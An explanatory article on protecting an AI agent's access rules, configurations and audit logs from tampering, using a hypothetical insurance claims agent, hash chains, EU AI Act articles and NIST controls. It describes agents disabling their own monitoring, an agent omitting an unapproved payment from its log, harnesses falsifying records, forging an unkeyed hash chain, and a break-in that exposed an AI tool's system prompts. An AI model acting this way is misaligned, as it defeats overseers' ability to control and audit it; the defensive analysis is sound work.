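# Tamper Resistance in AI Systems and the Limits of Protecting Access Rules, Configurations and Logs

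## What tamper resistance means for an AI service

An AI service in daily use is a model plus a good deal of ordinary software. The model receives standing instructions, files set which systems it may touch, an automated process puts new versions into use, and logs record what happened. Someone who alters these parts can change what the service does, or change the account of what it did, without touching the model at all. Tamper resistance is the degree to which such a component is hard to alter without authorisation. It is always a matter of degree. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, an encyclopedia entry, remarks that marketing departments like the word "tamper-proof", while the engineers who build the devices regard it as an aspiration and talk about particular techniques instead. (Researchers also use "tamper resistance" for the difficulty of retraining a model with downloadable weights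 so as to strip out its safeguards, which is a different question.)

### An example: the claims agent

An insurer might handle household claims with an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a database or an email account. The agent reads a claim, looks up the policy and writes to the customer. It pays claims up to £2,000 by itself and passes larger ones to a human adjuster. Six components of this service matter for tamper resistance.

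| Component | What it is | What an unauthorised change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that determine the model's output | Swap in another model, for instance one that approves any claim containing a certain phrase |
| System prompt | The insurer's standing instructions, sent with every conversation | Make the agent refuse valid claims, or disclose customers' data, from the next conversation on |
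| Tool-permission file | The list of tools the agent may use, with limits | Raise the payment limit from £2,000 to £200,000 |
| Serving configuration | The settings for which model version runs, with which filters and logging | Bring back an outdated model, or switch the logging off |
| Deployment pipeline | The automated steps that test and release new versions | Slip any of the changes above into every future release |
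| Audit log | The time-ordered record of security-relevant events | Hide a payment, or pin it on the wrong employee |

Unlike changes to access rules or configurations, altering the audit log leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and affects only what other people can later find out.

### Resistance, evidence, response and recovery

Suppose someone raises the payment limit in the permission file. Prevention would have meant denying that person's account write access to the file. Detection might be a nightly comparison of the file with the approved copy, which still leaves up to a day of oversized payments. Response is the automatic action taken when the two differ, such as suspending all payments. Recovery means restoring the approved file and getting the money back, although the second may be impossible.

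People often confuse tamper resistance, tamper detection and tamper evidence, partly because the terms come from physical devices. ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015), an international technical specification, explains the difference with a bank. The vault makes theft hard, which is resistance. An alarm goes off during the attempt, which is detection. Some protections leave marks that show an inspector afterwards that somebody tried, which is evidence. For hardware, then, detection means that the device itself registers the attempt, while evidence requires a person to inspect it. The distinction is less clear for files and logs. Here, tamper evidence means that an alteration can be discovered afterwards if someone checks, so it is worth very little if nobody does.

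The hardware list omits recovery, which an AI service needs. An indictment that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 alleges that a dismissed contractor deleted about 96 databases of government information in February 2025. About a minute after one of the deletions, according to court documents, the contractor asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Investigators could reconstruct events almost to the minute, but certain agencies permanently lost every public-records request from 14 to 18 February, according to The Record, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

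### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The clearest official grading of evidence and response is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts or signs data with them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it as FIPS 140-3, and NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) takes its technical content from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. A chip maker's primer, AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), gives the physical requirements in short form:

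1. Level 1 requires production-grade components with a standard protective coating on the chips, and nothing more.
2. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as a seal, and a covering that keeps an observer from seeing how the module works inside.
3. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure, and mechanisms that notice when someone opens a cover and immediately erase the unprotected keys. Seals must carry individual numbers at this level, which makes it harder to break one and stick on a fresh one.
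4. Level 4 extends detection and response from the covers to the entire enclosure, and adds protection against faults that an attacker induces on purpose.

Levels 3 and 4 also deal with an attacker who overheats the module or supplies it with too little voltage. According to a table by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), Level 3 lets the maker either build in protection or test that extreme temperatures and voltages do no harm, while Level 4 requires the protection.

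The standard requires tamper evidence from Level 2 and automatic response from Level 3. Most of the claims agent would struggle to reach Level 3 because most of it is software. A draft of the standard capped software modules at Level 2 overall (NIST, 2009), and a permission file has no physical cover for a sensor to monitor. The response required at the higher levels also does not suit every component. Erasing a key during a break-in makes sense because the thief gets nothing and the owner can issue a new one. But a log that erased itself at the first sign of tampering would destroy the evidence an intruder wants to remove.

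NIST warns in the standard that conformance alone does not make a module secure, so a certificate is only limited evidence of security. The stated goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The version of the standard also matters to buyers, because NIST scheduled modules certified under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies can keep modules on that list only in existing systems.

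### Four parties who might make the change

How much a protection is worth depends on who is trying to get past it, and for the claims agent there are four candidates.

An outside intruder has no legitimate access and has to find a way in. An example from March 2026 is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security firm CodeWall's own account of breaking into Lilli, the internal AI tool of the consultancy McKinsey. Lilli's programming interface had more than 200 documented entry points, and 22 of them required no login. One of those 22 inserted field names from incoming requests directly into database commands. CodeWall's automated attacker used it to gain read and write access to the production database, which also held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall did not change the prompts, but one database command would have been enough to do so, without new code or a release. The firm sells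 this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a dramatic story. Still, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it was fixed within hours. The statement reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data and did not mention the prompts.

A privileged administrator does not need to exploit a vulnerability, because the job already provides access. If the indictment is right, the contractor in the deletion case fits this category.

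The agent itself can also tamper with the service, since it holds credentials, can run commands, and may be able to edit a file that keeps it from finishing a task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

People forget that the company operating the service may want to tamper with its records, since it is usually the one buying the protection. An insurer in court over wrongly refused claims might want to alter certain log entries, and it owns every machine the log is on. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence about agents, discusses this problem for append-only logs, which accept new entries but no changes to old ones. Such a log may provide tamper evidence, but an outsider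 still has to trust the operator if the log runs inside the operator's own domain.

A measure that stops one of these parties may not stop another. Requiring a login at every entry point would have closed CodeWall's route, but an administrator can log in. Requiring two people to approve each change to the permission file stops an administrator acting alone, but the company can instruct both approvers. Removing the agent's write access to the log stops the agent from altering it, provided it cannot get someone else's credentials, but has no effect on the other three parties. Sending a daily copy of the log to an outside auditor does constrain the company, at least for entries the auditor already has, but it doesn't prevent tampering, and an intruder could still rewrite the system prompt.

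### Hashes, keys and chains

Most tamper evidence for files and logs relies on three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of some data. A hash function turns input of any length into output of a fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same output. Changing one digit in the permission file changes its hash completely. But anyone can compute a hash, so someone who edits the file can also replace a hash stored next to it. Storing the hash there therefore protects only against accidents and careless attackers.

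A message authentication code is a fingerprint that also depends on a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid code for an altered file. But checking a code requires the same key, so anyone who can check codes can also forge them.

A digital signature avoids that drawback by using a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. An auditor can therefore verify the insurer's signature without being able to forge it.

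These tools protect one item at a time. A log is a sequence, and someone might remove an entry or change the order while leaving every remaining entry intact. A hash chain deals with this by putting the hash of each entry into the next one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorisation service that runs on a different machine from the agent, each row's hash covers the previous row's hash, the row's sequence number and the row's content:

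hash(n) = H( hash(n − 1), n, content(n) )

Here is a log of three entries from the claims agent. Real hashes are much longer, and these four-character ones are invented.

| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 agent opens claim 4471 | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 09:02 agent pays £18,000 on claim 4471 | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | 09:05 agent closes claim 4471 | b27c | e051 |

Entry 2 shows £18,000, which is over the £2,000 limit. Suppose someone hides this by changing the amount to £1,800 and leaves the rest alone. A checker who recomputes the hash of entry 2 now gets, say, 64d8, which does not match the b27c in the table, revealing the edit. If the forger also changes the hash in entry 2 to 64d8, the check fails at entry 3, which still gives b27c as the previous hash.

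But the forger can also put 64d8 into entry 3 as the previous hash, recompute entry 3's own hash, which comes to 91f3, and store that. Since entry 3 is the last entry, the whole file now verifies, and no step required a secret. A short program could do the same for a million entries. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because deleting entries 2 and 3 leaves a valid chain of one entry.

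An unkeyed chain on its own therefore detects an edit only if the editor could not or did not recompute every later hash, so it does not protect against someone who controls the whole file. The forgery above can be detected only if someone recorded the original final hash, e051, in a place the forger could not reach. A hash recorded this way is called an anchor. The *aiAuthZ* design includes a function that returns the latest hash for this purpose, and *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that a privileged rewrite of the entire table can be detected only against an external anchor.

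If every log entry carries an authentication code or a signature, a forger needs the key, so the protection depends on where the key is kept. Anyone who takes over the machine that holds the log can also use a key stored there. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agents' records on a scale from 0 to 3: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. The top grade is for records that third parties can verify without relying on the original system. This ranking is reasonable for most attackers. But the insurer holds its own signing key and can sign a rewritten history as easily as a true one, so a signed log without an anchor is weak evidence in a dispute with the company that signed it.

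An insurer has to delete personal data at some point, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a digest of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content and still verify the chain.

### Integrity and completeness

Everything so far concerns integrity, which means that stored information has not been altered since it was recorded. Integrity does not guarantee completeness, which means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded. A log can have perfect integrity and still be incomplete, for example if an important payment was never recorded.

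*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm's agent sends documents by email and its log is signed and hash-chained. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. The valid signature does not help determine whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its logged path, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

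Zhao also proves that no better check of the log could have helped. Applied to the claims agent, the proof compares two possible cases. In the first, the agent makes two payments, both with approval, and logs both. In the second, it makes the same two payments and then a third without approval, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, signatures and anchors, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same result in both cases. But "every payment had approval" is true in the first case and false in the second, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". The solution is a record that someone other than the agent writes.

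This proof assumes that the audited party may omit things but never invents them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both omission and invention on the coding tool aider. Aider is a harness, a program that runs an agent, calls its tools and records what happened. The team added a hash chain to aider's record and then made aider falsify it. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. As Zhao notes, a log outside the harness flagged all 28. The invented sentences show that integrity doesn't guarantee truth either, because an entry can be false when it is written and never change afterwards.

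Logs can have gaps even without an attacker. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, unmodified. When the model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this or one similar behavior, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet all 19 looked complete. The same team checked whether sixteen agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by the framework's own software.

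Their remedy was a second ledger, kept outside the harness at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on its surroundings. Comparing the ledger and the record in both directions exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests ran in a sandbox that the researchers controlled, which is an easier setting than an insurer's network. Some designers deliberately leave the problem out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal and guarantees only the integrity of the events that reach it.

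The insurer already has a second ledger, its bank statement. The bank writes it, and every payment from the account appears on it, but it does not show the claims that the agent wrongly refused.

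## What the EU AI Act and NIST's security controls require

Organisations can consult two texts to learn how well they must protect their AI logs and settings. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds companies that supply or use certain AI systems in the EU, but its requirements are broad. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, is far more precise, but it is mandatory only for US federal agencies and contractors that have agreed to follow it. Anyone else, including the insurer with the claims agent, can adopt it voluntarily.

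### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's logging rules and the cybersecurity rules in its Article 15 apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 55 puts separate cybersecurity duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The only insurance uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, are assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that settles household claims does neither, so it is probably not high-risk. The same company would come under the rules if it used a similar agent to price life insurance in the EU.

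The rules for high-risk systems are not yet binding because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. In a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the change.

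If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A life insurer that starts using a pricing system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design would therefore have no duty under the Act to log anything. It is unclear whether rewriting a system prompt counts as a significant change in design. This matters a lot for a system built on a language model, because the prompt determines much of what the system does.

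### Article 12 and automatic logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially since its assessment. They must also help the provider (the company that developed the system) monitor it after the sale, and let the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

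Article 12 does not address what happens to a log entry after the system writes it. It does not mention hashes, signatures, separate storage or limits on who may edit the file. A plain text file that any administrator can change would satisfy the wording.

The article can reasonably be read as implying more. Its stated aim is "a level of traceability", and a log that anyone can rewrite provides little traceability. A draft European standard on logging, the CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, supports this reading. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from the logs for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority can hardly check either from a file that the company could have rewritten. But "a level of" doesn't specify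 how much traceability is required, and this argument falls well short of establishing a duty to use hash chains and anchors.

### Article 15 and unauthorised third parties

Article 15 is the Act's cybersecurity provision for high-risk systems. The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That description would fit CodeWall if it had used its database access to rewrite the prompts of McKinsey's Lilli, because an outsider would have changed the system's outputs through a vulnerability.

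It fits the other three candidates badly. An administrator is authorised and does not need to exploit a vulnerability. The agent is part of the system, so it is hard to call it a third party. The company that operates the service is not a third party to its own system.

The Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions may not protect the audit log, even against an outsider. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that these provisions demand resilience against performance disruptions. Deleting a log entry does not change the system's use, outputs or performance. If they are right, an intruder who removes one payment from the log has not caused the kind of harm the provisions address.

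Other parts of Article 15 are broader. The first paragraph requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity without limiting it to any particular attacker, and security engineers normally treat protecting logs as part of cybersecurity. The fourth requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. This might cover an agent that overwrites its own permission file while trying to finish a task. Neither paragraph sets a level of protection that an auditor could test, and the measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks.

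The article is more specific about attacks unique to AI. Where appropriate, companies must prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as data poisoning (manipulating the training data) and inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. The listed attacks all concern the data, the model or its inputs, and none involve permission files, serving configurations or logs.

The 2026 amendment added a second route to compliance, which leads to a stricter rule for some products. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the corresponding conditions of that law. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements include protecting data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised, and reporting corruption. This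 is the closest EU law comes to requiring tamper evidence for the components in the claims agent, but it offers little protection against a dishonest insurer, because the insurer is the user and can authorise any change.

The AI Act therefore does not expressly require tamper-evident logs. A court could interpret Articles 12 and 15 as requiring them, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could reasonably argue that access restrictions are enough.

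### Articles 19 and 26: keeping logs for six months

Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the matching duty for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control and apply unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions, including insurers, keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

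The duty to keep logs arguably includes a duty to keep them unaltered, because both articles concern logs that the system generated automatically, and a file that somebody has edited by hand no longer quite fits that description. On this reading, an insurer that changes £18,000 to £1,800 in an entry has broken the retention rule, although the rule does nothing to help anyone detect the change.

The Act relies on penalties to deal with a company that falsifies its own records. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, sole responsibility for certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. The Office can inspect a company's premises, seal its records and order it to retain data. It can also fine a company for supplying misleading information and add daily penalties of up to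 5% of average daily turnover or income until the company complies with an inspection. If the insurer built its agent on another company's model, national authorities would normally supervise it instead of the Office.

The Office can act on an infringement for up to five years, much longer than the minimum retention period for logs. A company could lawfully delete a log after six months, provided that period suited the system's purpose, and be investigated over the same events four years later, when an order to retain data would come too late to preserve the log.

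### The draft standards on logging

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Companies do not have to follow them, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Two standards deal with logging.

The European draft is prEN 18229-1, the source of the traceability definition above. It has been in enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, since 28 May 2026. CEN, the European standards committee, plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline. One clause is titled "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". The table of contents shows it starting on the same page as the clauses before and after it, so it can't go into much technical detail.

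If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the company to keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may well take longer than six months. The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", following an older ISO standard. By that definition, the claims agent's log loses its integrity as soon as one payment is missing, even if nobody has ever altered an entry. A hash chain would not detect the missing payment, so a company that buys a hash-chained log and reports that it has "integrity" may be claiming more than the log can guarantee.

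Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international committee works out the technical content, in ISO/IEC 24970, and the European standard connects that content to the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, already lists it with the year 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft.

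An earlier draft from November 2025, available in the CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, shows how strongly the committee was willing to commit itself. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a mere possibility. The provisions on integrity are spread over all three:

- The organisation *shall* identify its own security and privacy requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality.
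- Logging functions *shall* produce logs that accurately represent the events chosen for logging.
- Log entries *should* be recorded in a way that ensures data integrity over time.
- Logging *can* include checks that the data are accurate, complete and free of tampering.

The tamper check matters most here, but it is optional, and the binding part requires the organisation to work out what it needs. The accuracy requirement is still useful because a hash chain doesn't prevent false entries from being added. The draft also requires documentation of what happens when something fails, for example when the log's memory is full. An attacker may be able to stop the recording by flooding the log with harmless events, without altering any entries.

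A later clause of the same draft covers log storage. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the organisation must decide who can read, write or delete logs, and it must keep secure backups of the logs it needs for legal purposes. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them once they no longer need them. These access rules do not protect the logs from the organisation that sets the rules.

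### The SP 800-53 controls

SP 800-53 describes hundreds of measures, called controls. Many have optional additions, called enhancements, which are identified by numbers in brackets. NIST groups the controls into three minimum sets, called control baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. These are different from a particular system's configuration baseline. Ten controls provide most of the protection for rules, configurations and logs.

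| Control | What the organisation must do | Lowest impact level at which it is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert someone when it detects any of these | Low |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence of who performed certain actions | High |
| AU-12, audit record generation | Make the chosen components record the chosen types of event | Low |
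| CM-2, baseline configuration | Document the approved configuration and keep it current | Low |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Review, approve and record changes before making them | Moderate |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Limit who can make changes, physically and through software | Low |
| CM-6, configuration settings | Choose the most restrictive workable settings, and monitor changes to them | Low |
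| CM-14, signed components | Refuse to install software without an approved digital signature | None |
| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Use tools that detect unauthorised changes, and act on what they find | Moderate |
| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | Run a programme to protect systems and components against tampering | High |

The configuration controls are easiest to understand together. Suppose the insurer decides to raise the agent's payment limit from £2,000 to £3,000. Under CM-2, the insurer already has the permission file with the old limit on record as the approved version. Under CM-3, someone proposes the change, someone else considers its effect on security, and the insurer records the decision. Under CM-5, only a few accounts can write the new file. The approved baseline then shows £3,000. If a nightly SI-7 check finds £200,000 in the running system,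 the insurer knows that the change bypassed the process, because no approval for it exists. Without CM-2 and CM-3, the check would find a difference, but nobody could tell whether it came from an attack or a colleague's routine update.

CM-14 goes further than SI-7 because it stops an unsigned component before installation. It is in none of the three minimum sets, so even an agency with a high-impact system uses it only by choice. It doesn't protect against someone who steals the signing key, or a legitimate holder who means harm, because a signature shows only that someone with the key approved the file.

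SR-9, "Tamper Resistance and Detection", is a supply chain control. It mainly addresses the modification or substitution of components on their way to the customer and throughout their life, for example a server that arrives with an altered chip. It adds little to CM-5 and SI-7 for protecting a permission file.

### AU-9 and its enhancements

On its own, AU-9 leaves the method of protection to the organisation. The seven enhancements are more concrete:

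1. Hardware-enforced write-once media hold the log. (Cloud providers sell storage with a similar effect.)
2. A physically separate system stores the records.
3. Cryptography protects the integrity of the log and of the logging tools.
4. Only a subset of the privileged users can manage logging.
5. Two people must approve before anyone moves or deletes records.
6. Certain privileged users have read-only access to the log.
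7. The log is on a machine with a different operating system, so that one vulnerability doesn't expose both.

The second enhancement is probably the most valuable against an intruder who has taken over the agent's machine, since the intruder then has to break into another machine as well. The fourth and fifth are meant to constrain the administrator. None of the seven removes the log from the insurer's control. The third comes closest, but the catalogue does not require another party to hold the keys or an anchor.

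For moderate-impact systems, only AU-9 itself and its fourth enhancement are mandatory. High-impact systems must also use separate storage and cryptographic protection. The other four enhancements are never mandatory. An agency could therefore keep a moderate-impact AI system's log on the same machine as the agent, without signing or hash-chaining the entries, and still meet the minimum, as long as it restricted and monitored access to the log.

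AU-12 requires the log to be complete, but only for the event types and components that the organisation has selected. If the insurer chooses to log payments but not refusals, leaving out the refusals doesn't violate AU-12. AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed an action. Most AI agents are such processes. If the claims agent and three human adjusters all make payments through one service account, the log can prove that the account paid £18,000, but not which of them made the payment. The agent needs its own identity for the insurer to meet AU-10.

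The organisation also decides many details that the catalogue leaves open, including which actions need proof of authorship, how often to run integrity checks and what to do when one fails. This flexibility makes sense because the catalogue has to suit both a weather service and a weapons laboratory. But it also means that two organisations can both report that they have implemented SI-7 when one checks its permission file every minute and the other once a year.

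### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is preparing overlays of these controls for AI. An overlay selects controls for a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. The planned overlays will cover AI-specific components such as model weights and configuration settings, according to the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS in October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

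The work is late. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) said it intended to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, a quarter that ended on 30 June. On 20 October the project page still listed only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast when machines will need repair or screen job applicants. The overlay for agents comes last in the planned series, and NIST hopes to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

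The outline's proposed controls for predictive AI include CM-2, CM-3, CM-5, CM-6, SI-7 and an enhancement for automatic responses to integrity violations. They don't include AU-9, AU-10, CM-14 or SR-9. These omissions may not matter much, since NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that organisations have already implemented the moderate set, which includes AU-9. But the moderate set doesn't require separate or cryptographically protected log storage. Unless the overlay for agents adds these protections, a federal agency could follow NIST's AI guidance fully and still keep its agents' logs where the agents might be able to reach them.

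In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible demonstration project, NIST staff ask how to make an agent's record of what it did and intended verifiable and "tamper-proof" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). They also ask how to tie an agent's actions back to the person who authorised them. These questions were issued for public comment, which closed on 2 April 2026, and they impose no requirements.

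As worded, the logging question is more ambitious than it looks. If agents write their own logs, Zhao's proof about omitted entries applies to them. Intent is even harder to verify. A harness can record the reason a model gives for a payment, and a hash chain can show that nobody has changed that text since, but neither can show that the stated reason was the real one. Booth and colleagues list candidate standards for the project, such as the authorisation protocol OAuth and the identity framework SPIFFE. These establish who an agent is and what it may do, which is useful for AU-10, but none is a standard for protecting logs.

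### The claims agent, component by component

The insurer could combine the controls roughly as follows. The numbers in brackets are enhancements.

| Component | Harm if altered | Who legitimately writes it | Controls | Realistic aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Wrong decisions on any number of claims | The model's supplier | CM-14, SI-7 | Prevention, by refusing files without the supplier's signature |
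| System prompt | Wrongful refusals or leaked data | A small team, after review | CM-3, CM-5, SI-7 | Prevention of direct edits; detection of harmful edits that passed review |
| Tool-permission file | Payments far above the limit | The head of claims with a security officer, never the agent | CM-5(4), CM-6, SI-7 | Prevention, because the money may be gone by morning |
| Serving configuration | An outdated model, missing filters or no logging | The operations team, often daily | CM-2, CM-6, SI-7 | Fast detection and automatic restoration |
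| Deployment pipeline | Any of the above, in every release | A few platform engineers | CM-3, CM-5, CM-14 | Prevention against outsiders; detection against the engineers themselves |
| Audit log | A hidden payment, or blame for the wrong person | The logging service, which only adds entries | AU-9(2), AU-9(3), AU-10, AU-12 | Prevention against the agent and most staff; only detection against the insurer |

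The last column depends largely on how often a component changes. Hardly anyone needs to change the payment limit, so the insurer can make changes slow and awkward by applying CM-5(4), which requires two people to authorise each one. The same rule for the serving configuration would delay the operations team every day. People would soon approve each other's changes without reading them, or find a way around the rule. Detecting changes quickly works better for that configuration, provided the approved copy is stored where the person making the change can't edit it.

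The first row applies only if the insurer has the weights. If it instead sends each request to a model on the supplier's servers, as many companies do, it has no file to check. The insurer can record the name of the model version that the supplier reports, but neither the EU articles nor the ten controls give it a technical way to verify that name.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Measures that make a log hard to alter also make it hard to delete, and EU law sometimes requires deletion. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not keep personal data for longer than they need it, and people can in many cases demand that they erase it. The claims agent's log contains a lot of this data. An entry about a burglary might include a name, an address, a list of valuables and the dates when the house was empty.

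The AI Act settles only part of the conflict. The 2026 amendment confirms that the Act does not affect the GDPR, and the six-month retention rule does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. But the GDPR has an exception for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation, so the two laws are nearly circular, with each deferring to the other. The most sensible reading is probably that the insurer keeps the log for the first six months, because the retention rule is a legal obligation, so the GDPR's exception applies and the GDPR does not "provide otherwise". After that, the insurer needs another reason to keep the data, such as a duty under financial services law or a lawsuit it expects, and it must delete the data once no such reason remains.

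By then the insurer may be unable to comply. Suppose it put the log on write-once storage for ten years to convince its auditors, but a customer's data should be deleted after seven. The storage will block deletion for another three years, even if there is a good legal reason for it.

It helps to keep personal data out of the log. An entry can contain a claim number and an amount while the name and address remain in the claims database, where the insurer can delete them. *aiAuthZ*'s method of chaining a digest of the sensitive content is similar, but if the content is a name and a postcode, someone with a list of residents can compute the digest of every combination until one matches. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before computing the digest, and deleting that number together with the content.

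Sometimes the log has to contain the content itself, for instance because an auditor wants to read the agent's actual letters to customers. A common proposal for this case is to destroy the encryption key, also known as crypto-shredding. It works in four steps:

1. The insurer creates a separate key for each customer and stores the keys outside the permanent log.
2. The logging service encrypts the personal part of each entry with that customer's key. The hash chain covers the encrypted text.
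3. While the key exists, authorised people can decrypt and read the entries.
4. When the data have to go, the insurer destroys the key and every copy of it. The encrypted text stays in the log and the chain still verifies, but nobody can read that customer's entries any more.

It is uncertain whether destroying the key counts as erasure in law. The GDPR does not define erasure, and neither it nor the AI Act mentions destroying keys. The GDPR protects information about identifiable people, and it judges identifiability by the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If no key exists and the encryption is sound, no such means remain. But the encrypted data still exist, and the GDPR elsewhere treats encrypted data as personal data that outsiders cannot read, although in that passage somebody still has the key. An old backup might contain a forgotten copy of the key, and it is difficult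 to prove to a regulator that none does. Encryption that is sound today may also fail before a ten-year log expires. The unencrypted parts of an entry, such as the time, the amount and the claim number, may also identify the customer if another database links them to a name.

The method also weakens the log as evidence. Anyone who can destroy keys can make entries unreadable. An insurer accused of wrongly refusing claims could do this to hide evidence almost as effectively as by deleting the entries, and could use data protection as an excuse. The chain would still show that entries existed and when. To tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up, an investigator would also need a protected record of each key's destruction, with the reason and the names of those who approved it. That record would have to exclude customer data, which would eventually need to be erased too.

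## The access control matrix and the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman theorem

Under NIST's CM-5 control, the insurer has to limit who can change each component. The standard way to write such limits down is an access control matrix, a table with a row for each actor, a column for each resource, and in each cell the actor's rights over the resource. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, used one to describe the very different protection mechanisms of existing computer systems in a common form. The insurer's matrix might look like this, with a dash for no rights:

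| | Model weights | System prompt | Permission file | Serving configuration | Pipeline script | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | – | read | read | – | read, write | – |
| Head of claims | – | read | read, write | – | – | read |
| Platform engineer | read | read | read | read, write | read, write | read |
| Deployment pipeline | write | write | write | write | run | – |
| Logging service | – | – | – | read | – | append |

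The deployment pipeline has both a row and a column, because it is a program that acts under its own account and a script that someone can edit.

Real systems rarely store the whole table, because most cells in a large table are empty. Some store each row with its actor, as a capability list, while others store each column with its resource, as an access control list. With access control lists, it's easy to see who can write the permission file, but finding everything the agent can do requires searching every list in the company.

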